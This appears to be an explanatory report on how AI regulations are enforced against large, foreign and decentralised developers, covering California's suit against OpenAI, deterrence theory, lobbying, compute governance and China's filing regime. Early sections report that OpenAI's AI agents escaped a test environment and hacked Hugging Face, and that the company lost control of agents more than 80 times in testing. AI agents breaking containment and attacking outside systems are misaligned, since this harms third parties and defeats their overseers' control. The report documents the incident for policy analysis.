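# Enforcing AI rules on large companies and decentralised labs across jurisdictions

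## Who has to be governed and what enforcement requires

AI regulation is the set of laws, official guidance and published promises that govern how organisations build and release artificial intelligence. Enforcement means finding breaches, proving them, and imposing consequences that take effect. Most rules for the most capable AI models date from 2023 or later, so governments have little experience of enforcing them. The organisations covered by the rules are also hard to regulate. Some are among the richest companies in the world, others answer to a foreign government, and a few are so small or so loosely organised that it is hard to say whom a court would summon.

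An incident at OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, shows how hard AI rules can be to enforce. In July 2026, AI agents, programs that use a model to pursue a goal over many steps without supervision, broke out of a test environment at the company and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. California already had a law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), that requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near the highest capability then available. But a state official told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

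Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI anyway on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which are older and broader than SB 53. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

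### The five steps of enforcement

For a rule to change what a developer does, authorities must establish jurisdiction over the developer, detect the breach, prove it, impose a sanction, and then collect the penalty or secure compliance with the order. If any of these steps fails, the rule has no effect.

Enforcement requires a law that covers the developer's conduct and a court or regulator with some hold on the developer, such as an office, a bank account or customers it could lose. California has both over OpenAI. European regulators have had only the first over Clearview AI, a US facial recognition company. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Clearview built its database by scraping billions of images from platforms like Facebook. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has extraterritorial reach, meaning that it applies to conduct or companies outside the EU.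 Fortune (2024) reported that Clearview's chief executive responded to a French fine in 2022 by saying that the company had no clients or premises in France and that EU privacy law did not apply to it. Even if the law does apply, enforcing it is a practical problem. Solomon (2025), a Greek investigative outlet, found that Clearview appears to have no offices or assets in the EU and that EU authorities have no direct power to seize assets in the United States. In Britain, the parties are still arguing about whether the law covers Clearview's conduct. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes an October hearing on how far UK law reaches firms abroad, at which the campaign group Privacy International argued that serving foreign police forces does not exempt a company.

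Detecting a violation requires either someone who can see inside the developer or harm that is visible from outside. In the OpenAI case, the harm was visible. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster. The public then learned the details from OpenAI and from outside investigators to whom OpenAI had given access. Those investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, Mission Local reported, and they agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked. A duty to report incidents should fill this gap, but the duty in SB 53 covers a limited set of events, mostly outside testing. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the statute. Nobody outside a developer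 may ever notice a skipped risk assessment, because it leaves no hacked company with a reason to complain.

To prove a violation, regulators need documents, people who can interpret them, and a standard definite enough to measure conduct against. California Attorney General Bonta's office served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The state's complaint says the company had answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI did admit to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company disputes that it stonewalls, and points to the technical and independent reports it has published.

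SB 53 has a separate weakness. It requires covered developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, defined as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but it sets no particular standards for what they disclose, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. A prosecutor therefore has to hold a company to its own document. An early dispute of this kind arose in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments, and therefore SB 53, by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident in its compliance. The group argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release, which is a reasonable expectation but a difficult basis for proving a violation.

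A sanction needs legal authority, and the available sanctions have different effects. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large frontier developers, according to the law firm O'Melveny. In the OpenAI suit, Bonta is seeking civil penalties, the profits from the allegedly risky practices, and an injunction, a court order that would make the company change how it works. For a company of OpenAI's size, the injunction may well matter more than the money. A developer can also challenge the rule itself in court, which could remove the authority before anyone uses it. In December 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block a different California law, which requires developers to disclose their training data. It called the law an unconstitutional "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues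 California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

Regulators sometimes collect only a small share of the fines they impose. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which polices many US technology companies for the whole EU, has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million, under half of one percent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). The companies can afford the fines, but Irish courts must confirm each one before it becomes payable, and that can take years.

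Clearview's case is worse because the company has ignored European fines totalling roughly €100 million, PPC Land reported. France fined it again in 2023 for failing to pay an initial €20 million fine. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. Foo and Marchandon, reporting for Reuters, described it as a test of whether criminal law can work where fines have had little effect. In the United States, by contrast, a lawsuit over the same scraping ended in a $50 million settlement, as Curl and Rozenshtein note. The most obvious of the many differences between the two legal systems is that American courts could enforce a judgment against Clearview.

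After a court grants an injunction, somebody has to check that the company obeys it. That requires detecting violations again, this time inside a company that has already lost in court.

### Training, compute and open weights

How far a government gets through these steps depends partly on what an AI model physically is. A trained language model is a file containing a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. At the start of training the weights are random. The computer takes a passage of text, uses the current weights to predict the next fragment of a word (a "token"), measures how far off the prediction was, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Later rounds of training adjust the weights to favour answers that people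 rate highly or solutions that pass automatic tests.

Compute is the computing power that goes into training or running a model. The unit for training is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one arithmetic operation by a computer. (FLOP per second is a speed. Training compute is a total, and people often confuse the two.) For ordinary language models a rule of thumb gives the total as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

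where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make each prediction and about four more to work out the corrections. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens thus needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, manages perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in practice, so a single chip would need about 500 years. Ten thousand of them finish in under three weeks.

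Regulators take an interest in hardware because large numbers of chips can be traced. Ten thousand chips need a building and a power supply, and their seller knows where they went. Several laws also use a compute threshold, a set amount of training compute, to decide which developers they cover.

A trained model's file is much easier to move than the chips used to train it. A developer can keep the file on its own servers and sell access to the model, as OpenAI does with its most capable models. The developer can then block a user, alter the model or switch it off, so a regulator with power over the developer has power over nearly every use of the model.

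A developer can also publish a model's weights, making it an open-weight model. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy without any contact with the developer, or train it further, including to remove its safeguards. If a court orders the developer to delete the original, the copies remain, and a government would have to act separately against each person or company holding one, often abroad. A rule about what an open-weight model may contain therefore has to be enforced before publication. Afterwards, governments can act only against the people who host or use the copies. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle", because countless such models are already free to download and many of them come from overseas.

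### Four kinds of developer

Large US companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the easiest for regulators to find. They have offices, staff and bank accounts in the United States, and customers and often subsidiaries in Europe and Asia, so regulators seldom lack jurisdiction over them. The later steps of enforcement are harder because these companies hold most of the evidence and can afford to contest a fine for years.

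Large Chinese companies, among them Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, are in much the same position towards Beijing. Their positions towards Washington or Brussels vary a good deal. Alibaba sells cloud services in many countries and has a foreign business to lose, while DeepSeek has little outside China that a foreign court could seize. Both publish the weights of many of their models, so the models are used in countries where the developer has hardly any presence.

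Small labs that publish open-weight models include the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, and Arcee AI, a US start-up. A court can easily summon them, and even a modest fine would hurt them. But a sanction can ruin a lab without changing the models it has already published. Many rules also exempt small developers to spare them the cost of compliance.

Decentralised projects train one model on computers that many parties contribute, ideally with no central coordinator. Nous Research, a US start-up, runs a network called Psyche for this purpose, and Prime Intellect and Pluralis Research have built comparable systems. For now there is usually a company behind the software, and so somebody to sue. If a project ever runs without one, there will be no obvious defendant, and the contributors may live in dozens of countries. Curl and Rozenshtein count this among the trade-offs in AI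 policy, since a measure that decentralises the industry may also make enforcement harder. Their map of the industry, which runs from chip manufacturers through cloud providers to end users, suggests a partial remedy, because a government that cannot reach the developer may still be able to reach a business the developer depends on.

### Law, guidance and pledges

Rules also differ in their legal force. Binding law is a statute or regulation whose breach carries a legal consequence. Administrative guidance sets out how an authority reads the law or what it expects. Ignoring guidance is normally no offence in itself, but a company that follows it can more easily show that it complied with the law. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models works roughly this way. Companies can choose whether to sign it, but the EU AI Act duties it spells out are binding. A voluntary commitment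 is a published promise that no statute requires, such as the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading AI companies signed in May 2024. These are among the lightest-touch frameworks compared in *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS.

These categories overlap. California alleges, as part of its case against OpenAI, that the company's public assurances about its safeguards misled people. If the court agrees, OpenAI will be liable under ordinary consumer law for promises that no AI statute required. SB 53 ties legal duties to a company's own promises more directly. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while empowering government to verify what they claim. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, was more critical, telling Fortune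 that the statute asks a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

In the United States, the binding rules for frontier developers come mainly from the states. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted such laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic support a comprehensive federal bill now before Congress, but it had not passed by mid-November (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). CSIS compared state, European and voluntary frameworks up to June 2026 and found that they include largely the same steps for developers: assess severe risks, reduce them, and publish a document explaining how. They differ much more on which developers they cover, and the EU covers more models than any of the US states.

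| Government | Kind of rule for AI developers | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| China | Binding law, with detailed administrative guidance | Registration with the regulator ("filing") and a security assessment before a generative AI service opens to the public |
| United States (federal) | Mostly voluntary commitments; binding export controls | Agreements that let the government test models before release; limits on what may go abroad |
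| California | Binding law (SB 53) | Published safety framework; incident reports, normally within 15 days |
| New York | Binding law (RAISE Act) | Published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois | Binding law (SB 315) | Published safety framework; compulsory evaluation by a third party |
| European Union | Binding law (AI Act), with an optional code of practice | Risk assessment, risk reduction and incident reports for models that pose systemic risk |

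## What makes a powerful company obey

The simplest theory of why companies obey rules treats breaking one as a business decision. In *Crime and Punishment*, the economist Gary Becker (1974, first published in 1968) assumed that people offend when they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. On this view, offenders have the same motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits.

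### The deterrence model

Suppose a breach brings a company a gain G, and that with probability p the company ends up paying a penalty F. On average the breach is worth

p × (G − F) + (1 − p) × G = G − p × F

Obeying the rule has a payoff of zero, so the company complies when G is less than p × F. Here p is the chance that detection, proof and collection all succeed, which is the product of the three individual chances.

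The following figures are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates of any real regulator:

- The authorities detect half of all breaches (0.5).
- They prove half of those they detect (0.5).
- They collect four-fifths of the penalties they impose (0.8).

That makes p = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. For a developer with €20 billion in annual turnover, a fine of 3% is €600 million. That is the ceiling the EU's AI Act sets for most breaches by providers of general-purpose models. But the expected loss is only €120 million, or about two days' sales. If skipping a safety test would bring in more than that by getting a model to market early, the company skips the test. To deter it, the fine would have to be five times the gain. On the same assumptions, California's cap of $1 million per violation gives an expected loss of $0.2 million, or about five minutes' sales.

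Delay lowers these numbers further. If the company pays five years after the breach and discounts future money at 10% a year, the €120 million shrinks to about €75 million. Ireland's billions in uncollected fines suggest a wait of several years is realistic.

In the formula, certainty and severity of punishment are interchangeable, so raising the detection rate from 0.5 to 0.75 deters as much as raising the fine from €600 million to €900 million. People with judicial experience commonly think that certainty matters more, but Becker showed that this is true only if offenders enjoy risk. Someone who dislikes risk fears a rare, ruinous penalty more than a frequent, modest one with the same expected value. It is hard to say which description fits frontier developers, although companies that stake billions on a single training run don't seem especially averse to risk.

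The model also explains why governments are often tempted to save money by employing few inspectors and threatening enormous fines. Inspectors cost money, while a fine only transfers it from the offender to the state. Becker saw continuous political pressure in this direction, but thought it might meet resistance because judges and juries may balk at convicting when the punishment is very harsh. AI regulation shows signs of the same habit. In 2024 the planned budget of the EU's new AI Office was €46.5 million, according to Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer in *Global AI Governance*, which is less than a tenth of the single fine in the example.

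### What the fine leaves out

Becker's full theory covers more than fines, because he converts prison and other punishments into an equivalent sum of money. But when people calculate the expected penalty, p × F, they usually include only the statutory fine in F, and a large company has other things to lose.

Investors are one source of pressure on a company to obey. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion and are moving towards stock market listings, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). A scandal that cut such a valuation by 1% would cost shareholders about $10 billion, many times the expected fine above. But investors have to learn of the breach and care about it, so reputation is a weak deterrent against breaches that nobody outside the company can see.

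Employees can put pressure on a company because they see more of its work than outsiders do and can leave. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) notes that employee protests led Google to withdraw from Project Maven, a US defence contract. It also cites a 2019 survey in which a considerable number of AI researchers said they would probably take part in workplace activism if asked to do work they objected to. Insurers can exert similar pressure by refusing cover or charging more for it, but only once lawsuits are likely enough for them to price the risk.

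Personal liability penalises the executive who took the decision, through disqualification or prosecution. With a corporate fine, shareholders pay and that executive may keep the bonus. This is why the Austrian criminal complaint against Clearview's managers is worth watching. Licences and court orders add a different kind of pressure, because a company can't budget for losing permission to operate, or for a contempt penalty that a judge raises every day until it complies, in the way it can for a fine.

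The model of companies weighing gains against penalties fits accidents less well. The hack of Hugging Face could have happened without anyone at OpenAI weighing the gains from it. Penalties can still work in such cases by making precautions worth paying for.

### The enforcement pyramid

Regulators rarely begin with their heaviest penalty, and there is a well-developed theory of why they shouldn't. In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite argued for combining persuasion with sanctions, and they arranged the options in a pyramid. At the wide base, a regulator advises and persuades. If that fails, it sends a warning, then seeks civil penalties, then criminal ones, and finally suspends or revokes the company's licence. It moves back down when the company starts to cooperate. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* describes this as arguably the most influential model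 of regulatory enforcement of recent years.

Starting with persuasion, at the bottom of the enforcement pyramid, takes few resources and avoids turning a cooperative company hostile. It works only if the regulator can really impose the severe sanctions at the top. Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation*, a later account of the theory, explains that companies are motivated to solve problems cooperatively at the bottom when they can see that the regulator is able to escalate. His earlier paper, *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, called such regulators "Benign Big Guns", "more able to speak softly when they carry big sticks".

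The moderate sanctions in the middle of the pyramid matter as much as the severe ones at the top. A regulator whose only sanction is closing a company down will not use it over a late incident report, and the company knows that. In Becker's terms, the penalty (F) is enormous, but the probability of incurring it (p) is close to zero for anything short of a catastrophe.

California's SB 53 lacks the upper half of the enforcement pyramid. Its strongest sanction is a capped penalty, since developers hold no licence that the state could suspend. The attorney general used older laws to seek an injunction against OpenAI.

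Applying responsive regulation to AI raises two problems. The theory assumes that the first breach does limited harm and that the regulator can respond before the second. After an open-weight release, a response comes too late because copies of the model are already out. The theory also assumes a state strong enough to escalate. Braithwaite accepts that poor countries struggle to do this against powerful corporations, and for them he proposes "networked escalation", in which a weak regulator brings in other organisations to add pressure it cannot apply alone. He cites a 2016 review of corporate crime deterrence and several other publications as evidence that responsive regulation works, mostly in fields such as tax and nursing homes, where regulators deal with the same parties year after year.

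### How companies can resist

Everything so far assumes that a government is willing to use its powers. The American political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that governments often hold back, even when no company bribes or threatens anyone. *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007) summarises his 1982 article as arguing that many market reforms automatically trigger a punishment in the form of unemployment or a sluggish economy. Businesses that expect lower profits invest less, jobs disappear, and voters blame whoever is in office. Politicians expect this, so they drop the reform.

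This is structural power, which differs from ordinary lobbying because an investor can influence a government just by deciding not to invest, without having to persuade it as a union or a church must. The New York Review of Books praised Lindblom's earlier book *Politics and Markets* for showing that business is not one interest group among equals. Blokland, in *Politics is no Match for Business*, sees the same "privileged position of business" in the dealings between Elon Musk and the social democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla built a car factory.

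The argument has considerable force in AI because governments are competing to attract the industry. Sastry and colleagues note that the United States and the EU each put up about $50 billion in subsidies for chip manufacturing. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), AI developers seeking regulatory relief also tie their requests to the rivalry with China, so that leniency looks like "the only patriotic option". Even before the current AI boom, Mark Zuckerberg's talking points for a 2018 Senate hearing included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

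A company can also threaten to leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that it might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the coming AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. Leaving a rich market costs a company its revenue there and gives competitors its customers, so the threat is often not credible. Withdrawing one service is cheaper, which makes that threat more credible. After Canada passed a law requiring platforms to pay news publishers, Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram there in August 2023 and kept everything else running. An AI developer can similarly withhold a new model from one jurisdiction.

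Companies also have an advantage in expertise, because regulators compete with a few well-paying firms for scarce technical staff. Some of the people regulators do hire later move to the companies they supervised. Hacker and colleagues regard these as serious obstacles to regulating the developers of general-purpose models, and point to the weak enforcement of the GDPR against big technology companies. They are more hopeful about regulating the many smaller businesses that build products on those models, because these businesses have less market power and are usually based in the regulator's own territory.

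When such advantages persist, the result may be regulatory capture, in which rules come to reflect the preferences of the regulated industry instead of the public's interests. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that fast innovation, an information gap between industry and regulator, and concentrated resources all make capture more likely, and that AI has all three. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites this risk in arguing against a central government regulator. It adds that capture can happen without corruption, and that the danger comes from lawyers, healthcare providers and universities as well as AI developers, because they too have interests to protect from AI. The risk is a good reason to design an agency carefully but a less convincing reason to have none, because companies also shape the rules where no agency exists. Braithwaite's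 remedy is to give third parties, such as public interest groups, a formal place in the process so that the regulator and the company never deal with each other alone.

### Lobbying and the 2026 elections

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying the US federal government in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any Big Tech firm. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) put the first-quarter total for 11 technology and AI companies and their trade associations at $20 million. These sums are tiny for companies of this size, which could spend many times more without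 a noticeable effect on their finances.

Election spending was larger and went mainly through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats in the 2026 cycle, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The industry was divided over regulation. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its rival Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

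The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher. Opposition on this scale might well discourage other legislators from writing AI laws, although Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety.

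By autumn the super PACs had become cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The most they spent on any of these races was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reported that Democrats won control of Congress and that anger over data centres helped them in key races, while groups favouring faster AI development struggled to win despite their spending. Altman had conceded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

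The cryptocurrency industry, whose methods the AI groups copied, had similar results in the midterms. Its main super PAC, Fairshake, could still advertise a success rate of about 92% because it won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but it won only 10 of the 18 competitive ones (White 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). White thinks much of Fairshake's leverage in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of its dominance, and that the results have weakened that leverage.

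So companies can end up on the losing side of an election, at least when voters are angry about something as concrete as a data centre. Lindblom's argument holds even so, because the new majority will still want investment and jobs. The immediate consequence may be more scrutiny. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises developers to prepare for inquiries early in the new Congress and to think carefully before making voluntary commitments. The second piece of advice suggests that holding companies to their promises may lead them to promise less.

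### What large developers depend on

Frontier AI is a heavy industry. Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties of compute make it easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI.

Training a frontier model is detectable because it takes tens of thousands of chips in a data centre that can cover several football fields, cost billions of dollars and need permits and an allocation of electricity. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, as much as tens of thousands of American homes. By one estimate in the paper, only about 140 data centres worldwide were in the largest class, above roughly 100 megawatts, in 2023.

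Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Data and algorithms are not, because anyone who has downloaded them can copy them almost for free. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Compute is also quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, while nobody has a good measure of a research team's talent. Finally, the supply of compute is concentrated. TSMC of Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and a few firms dominate chip design and the production of the lithography machines that chip factories need.

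The paper acknowledges that a developer could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial building, and that even a visible one reveals little about what is running inside. Finding out requires the owner to monitor customers and report on them, which raises privacy concerns. The paper's facts date from early 2024, but the main one still holds. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that most AI computing power still sits in relatively few large data centres and that a handful of factories produce virtually all high-end chips. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects chips to spread more widely unless governments intervene.

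Barnett also ranks the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI by how hard they would be to reverse. He classes company influence as reversible, the wide spread of hardware as difficult to reverse, and progress in training methods as almost impossible to reverse. If that ranking is right, lobbying matters most because it delays regulation, since voters can later replace a legislature captured by companies but can't undo the progress made in training methods.

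Physical dependence also changes how companies bargain with governments. Before a company builds a data centre, it can make several locations compete for the project. Once it has sunk billions into one of them, the host government has the stronger bargaining position, a shift economists call the obsolescing bargain. In AI this advantage doesn't last, because chips age quickly and the company will soon be looking for its next site. Local consent has nevertheless become a real constraint. Stan reported that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the day of the November elections.

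Dependence on TSMC gives leverage to Taiwan and to the United States, whose technology the factories use, but not to most of the countries where people use the models. Hacker and colleagues observe that only a handful of states, which they call "regulatory oligarchs", have been able to enforce digital rules abroad. Even in the United States, private companies hold part of the leverage. Most developers rent their compute from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, or belong to one of them, so a government that wanted to enforce rules through cloud providers would need the cooperation of companies with large AI interests of their own.

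### The comparison with banks

China's crackdown on its internet companies shows that a state can make very rich firms obey, but a one-party state has options that other states lack. Banking is a better test of what democracies can do. Banks are wealthy, hard for outsiders to understand and vital to the economy, and US federal examiners have inspected them since the 1860s.

About 9,000 American banks failed in four years during the Depression. The Banking Act of 1933 gave banks federal deposit insurance and, in exchange, made them choose between taking deposits and underwriting securities. J.P. Morgan & Co., the most powerful bank in the country, obeyed. It kept its deposits and gave up underwriting, and several of its partners left to found Morgan Stanley. Today examiners work permanently inside the largest American banks and can read internal records without first suspecting a breach, which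 makes breaches much easier to detect. Regulators can escalate from private warnings to formal orders, fines, the removal of executives, and finally the loss of deposit insurance or of the bank's charter.

Wells Fargo shows why the upper levels matter. After its employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, regulators fined the bank $185 million in 2016, less than a day's revenue. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred it from growing beyond its existing size, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it fixed its management to the regulator's satisfaction. Wells Fargo could not pay to have the cap lifted, and it stayed in place until June 2025.

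Inspection has failed badly as well. Examiners were inside the big banks before the 2008 crash. In 2013 the US attorney general, Eric Holder, told senators that the size of some banks made them difficult to prosecute, which is Lindblom's argument. In 2018 Congress loosened the rules for mid-sized banks, which Silicon Valley Bank had lobbied for. When that bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, who had detected the problems but had not escalated them in time.

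Banking therefore supports the view that a democracy can bring powerful firms under inspection, but banking met conditions that AI does not yet meet. Bank examiners use agreed measures of safety, such as how much capital a bank holds against its losses, and there is no equivalent for frontier models. Banks also depend on the state every day for a charter, insured deposits and access to emergency loans. An American developer needs no licence to train a model. It does need planning permission, grid connections and sometimes an export licence for sales abroad, but most of the agencies that grant these have no responsibility for AI safety. Congress set its terms for banks in 1933, when they needed rescuing, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public.

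## China: approval before release and punishment afterwards

A company needs the state's approval before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and is also an office of the Communist Party's central leadership. Chinese law calls the approval a "filing" (*bei'an*), which usually means notifying an authority for its records. For generative AI it works more like a licence, because officials test the service themselves and can hold a filing back until they are satisfied.

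### One chatbot's route to the public

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained a language model and wants to put a chatbot in the app stores. It has duties at five stages, and the CAC or its local offices handle nearly all of them.

| Stage | Legal basis | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Provisions on recommendation algorithms (2022) and on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-made or AI-altered media (2023) | CAC |
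| Security assessment | Provisions on services that can sway public opinion (2018); interim measures on generative AI (2023) | The company, then the provincial cyberspace office |
| Generative AI filing | Interim measures on generative AI (2023) | Provincial office, then the CAC in Beijing |
| Labelling | Labelling measures and a compulsory national standard (2025) | CAC, the industry and police ministries, and the broadcasting regulator |
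| Inspection after release | All of the above, plus the Cybersecurity Law | Mostly local cyberspace offices |

The algorithm filing is the simplest step. It covers services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", which includes nearly any chatbot open to the public. The company tells the CAC who runs the service, what kind of algorithm it uses and what it is for, and attaches its own risk assessment. The regulator then already knows whom to summon if something goes wrong.

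The security assessment takes more work. The 2023 measures ban certain output, such as incitement to subvert state power, and require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". The detailed tests come from TC260, a national committee that writes cybersecurity standards. Its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), which a national standard succeeded in November 2025, set these minimums:

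- Staff check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
- The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion to breaches of privacy. It puts at least 1,000 of them to the chatbot, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- A second bank holds at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse. It must refuse at least 95% of those the testers draw.
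- A third bank holds at least 500 questions that it should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history and politics. It may refuse no more than 5%.

Without the last test, a company could pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss China at all.

A 90% pass mark allows up to 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000. That may be tolerable for political content, since keyword filters catch many of the failures and one stray answer does little damage. It would be a poor standard for instructions on making a pathogen, where one answer could be enough to cause serious harm. Under the 2024 document, providers should also watch for longer-term dangers, including self-replication and help with biological weapons, but the document sets no test for them.

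The company then applies to its provincial cyberspace office, which tests the chatbot with its own questions and passes the application to Beijing. The process often takes months. A business that builds an app on someone else's filed model has the lighter duty of registering with the local office.

By 31 October 2026 the authorities had accepted 1,245 filings and registered another 955 apps and functions, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest bimonthly notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The totals at the end of June were 988 and 598, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The authorities therefore accepted about two new filings a day nationwide, a pace slow enough for officials to question each chatbot.

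Chinese regulators may look less closely at a service after they approve it. For September and October, the Cyberspace Administration of China lists 133 new filings and a change to one existing filing, although developers update their models constantly. Local offices may well hear about updates informally. But the public record suggests that approval applies to the service, and that a developer can put a more capable model into it under the same filing number.

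Foreign companies can use the system too. Apple had its Apple Intelligence service filed for tablets and laptops in November, according to a headline listed with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). If a foreign service reaches Chinese users without complying, the 2023 measures direct the CAC to have network operators block it. The state controls access to the market, so it does not need to collect a fine abroad.

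Once the Hangzhou chatbot is public, it must display its model's name and filing number and label what it produces. Four agencies jointly issued the labelling rules, which took effect in September 2025 (Loeb & Loeb, *China’s AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1*, 2025). A visible label marks the text, picture or video as machine-made. A hidden label in the file's metadata identifies the provider and gives the item a number, so a regulator who finds an offending video can trace it to the service that generated it. Platforms that distribute content must look for the hidden labels and add a warning to anything that appears to be AI-made (Mills, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, 2026).

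### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Local offices do most of the enforcement after release, and they usually start with a summons, a compulsory meeting where officials list a company's faults and the company promises to correct them. In March 2026 the internet regulator in Wuxi, a city in Jiangsu province, summoned a company that had neither registered its AI app nor carried out the safety evaluation, according to MLex's *AI company in China's Jiangsu summoned over registration breach as oversight tightens* (2026).

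Officials have gone further when a service produced banned material. In mid-2025 the Shanghai office found that several generative AI platforms had skipped their assessments and generated banned content, including pornography and violence. Some had to suspend their services pending a review, according to Li's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. In Chongqing that December, a regulator gave an AI platform a deadline for fixing its content controls and formally warned the staff responsible, according to MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025). Such a warning gives a manager a personal reason to care about the next inspection, even though it costs the company nothing.

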